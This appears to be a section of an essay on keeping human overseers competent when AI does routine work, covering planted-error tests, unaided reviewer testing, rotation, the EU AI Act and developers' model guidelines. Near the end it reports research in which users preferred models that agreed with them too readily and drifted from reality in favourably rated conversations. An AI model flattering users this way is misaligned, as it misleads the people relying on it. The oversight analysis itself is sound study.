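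A longer test is more reliable. If a test has reliability $r$, a test $k$ times as long has a reliability of

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. By this formula, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 planted images and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. The software at this airport added images to 2.9 percent of bags, so a screener would have to inspect more than 13,000 bags to see 390 of them. A caseworker who reviewed 50 files a day, with planted errors at the same rate, would need over a year to see as many.

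The scores also predicted how well screeners did in almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Earlier research had found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this result helps confirm that the scores reflect screeners' ability to detect real threats. But every screener at the airport saw planted images, so the study does not show that seeing them improves performance.

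The usual form of the system records how many planted threats a screener catches but not how often the screener stops harmless bags, so a higher score may mean only that the screener has become more suspicious. Airports can avoid this by inserting images of whole bags, some with a threat and some without. Screeners at another airport thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic, so screeners may learn to spot planted images instead of weapons.

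Programmes that test overseers' skills can themselves deteriorate. American airport screeners who catch too few planted images in a month may have to retrain, and those who fail a covert test must stop doing that task until they have retrained. Yet GAO had to recommend that airports submit complete results on planted images to the national database. GAO also reported that independent testing indicated the screening agency's own covert tests had probably overstated screeners' performance.

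Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the work of AI agents. A reviewer who misses one would take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data for other purposes, and that people may start working for the score. A baggage screener who catches a planted threat looks at the same bag again without it, but in AI work someone has to make sure that a planted bug the reviewer missed never reaches customers.

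### Testing reviewers without the AI

Planted errors show how well people check with their usual tools. To find out how they would manage alone, an employer has to take the tools away. Gan and Gan propose testing reviewers on new cases with known answers, both with and without the automated checker, and counting false alarms as well as misses. Suppose an organisation wants its reviewers to catch 90 percent of errors unaided while wrongly flagging 5 percent of sound work. They would need a sensitivity of

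$$d' = z(0.90) - z(0.05) = 1.28 + 1.64 \approx 2.93.$$

In Gan and Gan's illustration, the reviewers catch 50 percent at the same false-alarm rate, which gives them a $d'$ of 1.645. Evidence adds up in units of $d'^2$, so they would need about three times as much (a $d'^2$ of 8.56 compared with 2.71).

A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can easily show that a reviewer falls this far short, but it is much worse at detecting gradual decline. In the illustration, one period without practice lowers $d'^2$ by 0.37, which would cut detection from 50 to about 45 percent. If chance in the choice of cases were the only source of error, an employer would have to test about 36 reviewers twice each before their average decline was twice its standard error. With 400 sound cases per test instead of 100, about 16 reviewers would be enough. The extra sound cases help so much because 100 produce only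 about five false alarms, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

The choice of cases matters as much as the number. A checker may fail because the work has changed. Reviewers would then face unfamiliar cases, so testing them on familiar ones would overstate how ready they are. Tests with planted faults also cover only the types of fault that someone thought to plant. Gan and Gan suggest scoring the checker alone on new cases too, because a fall in its own $d'$ would reveal an unnoticed decline.

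The paper then proposes requirements borrowed from the reactor rules. Overseers would do a minimum amount of checking without aid, take a regular unaided test, and return under supervision if they fell below the minimum. No trial has shown that this preserves skill.

If an organisation finds its reviewers too weak when the checker fails, it can tell them to flag anything doubtful, which is quicker than training them. In the illustration, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent lifts detection from 21.5 to 50.6 percent for the organisation with the best checker, but it also leads to four times as many needless investigations of sound work.

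### Rotation, days without AI and judging first

Rotation is meant to limit fatigue and boredom. European rules allow airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for at most 20 minutes at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. Many airports would find longer periods more practical. The limit is consistent with the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited.

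Rotating staff every twenty minutes suits bag screening because each bag is separate. An AI agent's work builds on earlier steps, so someone who takes over halfway through has to learn what the agent has already done. If overseers rotate too often, none of them may understand the task well.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people alternate between working with and without AI, which should protect their skills as well as their attention. The colonoscopy studies are a rough test of this. The Polish and Japanese doctors both alternated, but detection without AI fell only among the Polish doctors, so days without AI don't guarantee that people will search as carefully as they used to.

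Days without AI can also harm the people the work is meant to help. If AI raises adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points, the average in the randomised trials, working without it one day in five would lower a clinic's overall rate by about 1.6 points. Practice on recorded cases would avoid this. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical training in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Whether such practice covers the same range of cases as routine work would need to be checked for each task.

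Asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's is meant to reduce automation bias. It reduced overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, but participants disliked it, and it did not help people learn in Gajos and Mamykina's study. It also takes longer, because people have to work through every case before getting any help.

But it leaves a record of what people thought before they saw the advice, which Mitchell and colleagues value as an audit trail. Once the right answers are known, an employer could also use it to track unaided performance without a separate test. The record would understate people's ability if they learned to enter a quick guess and wait for the AI, so the employer would have to monitor how long they spent on each initial answer.

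Making the work more varied and meaningful is intended to keep overseers engaged. Most of the tutors in Faas and colleagues' study felt more competent after such changes, but nobody measured whether they caught more mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend dropping productivity targets that reward quick approval and giving oversight to someone who does not benefit when the AI's work is approved. A programmer who supervises a coding agent usually does benefit, so separating the roles means paying a second person. That may be worthwhile for a hospital's software but not for a small website.

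### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act sets duties for both the companies that build high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Gan and Gan summarise Article 14 as requiring a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, including by being aware of automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers must be able to interpret the system's output and to disregard, override or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

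These duties match much of what Sterz and colleagues think effective oversight needs. Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of them, because neither training nor instructions prevented that bias in the research Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act also does not specify how people should stay competent once the AI does the routine work, or how to check that they can cope when an automated component is unavailable. A hospital could appoint a radiologist with twenty years of experience who then reads scans with AI for another ten, and the Act would not specify how to check that the radiologist can still read them unaided. Reactor operators, by contrast, have to pass an operating test every year.

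Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that people often cannot provide the oversight that laws of this kind demand, and that requiring it anyway can make a flawed system look legitimate. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. The Dutch benefit office, where civil servants reviewed unexplained risk scores, fits this description.

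Gaube and colleagues share some of this worry, but one could reply to it using their definition of oversight. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and treat it as one layer of protection among several. A law based on that definition would require an agency to show that its reviewers catch enough of a system's errors, which it could do with planted errors and unaided tests. If the reviewers failed, the agency would have to change the system or stop using it, so the requirement would reveal a flawed system rather than give the agency an excuse to keep it.

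This reply depends on someone demanding the evidence. A duty to appoint competent people largely fails to answer Green's objection if nobody tests whether they stay competent. Dropping the duty would not solve the problem either, because even poor reviewers stop some errors. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, a few testers refused dangerous commands.

### Rules for the AI systems themselves

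Developers can also ask their models to protect people's ability to think for themselves. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train Claude, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but Claude should treat the request differently if the person has said they want to improve. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has listed human agency among five central values since October 2026.

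The constitution's standard suits private users better than overseers. A busy reviewer might endorse a quick answer even on reflection, but the patients or benefit claimants who depend on that reviewer's skill take no part in the conversation. The employer can better protect them, for example by setting the system to show its verdict only after the reviewer has given one.

User ratings are a poor measure of whether models support independent thinking. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. They also describe a study of real conversations with Claude that found patterns of users' beliefs, values or actions becoming less in line with reality, although users rated those conversations favourably. Neither study measured skill or tested whether a model followed its developer's rules.

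Testing people after they stop using the model would be more informative. Bastani and colleagues did this in their school experiment, where a chatbot that gave hints avoided the harm the ordinary version caused. But the researchers built the hint-giving version for pupils who were there to learn mathematics, whereas a general-purpose assistant has to infer from the conversation whether the person needs to learn anything.
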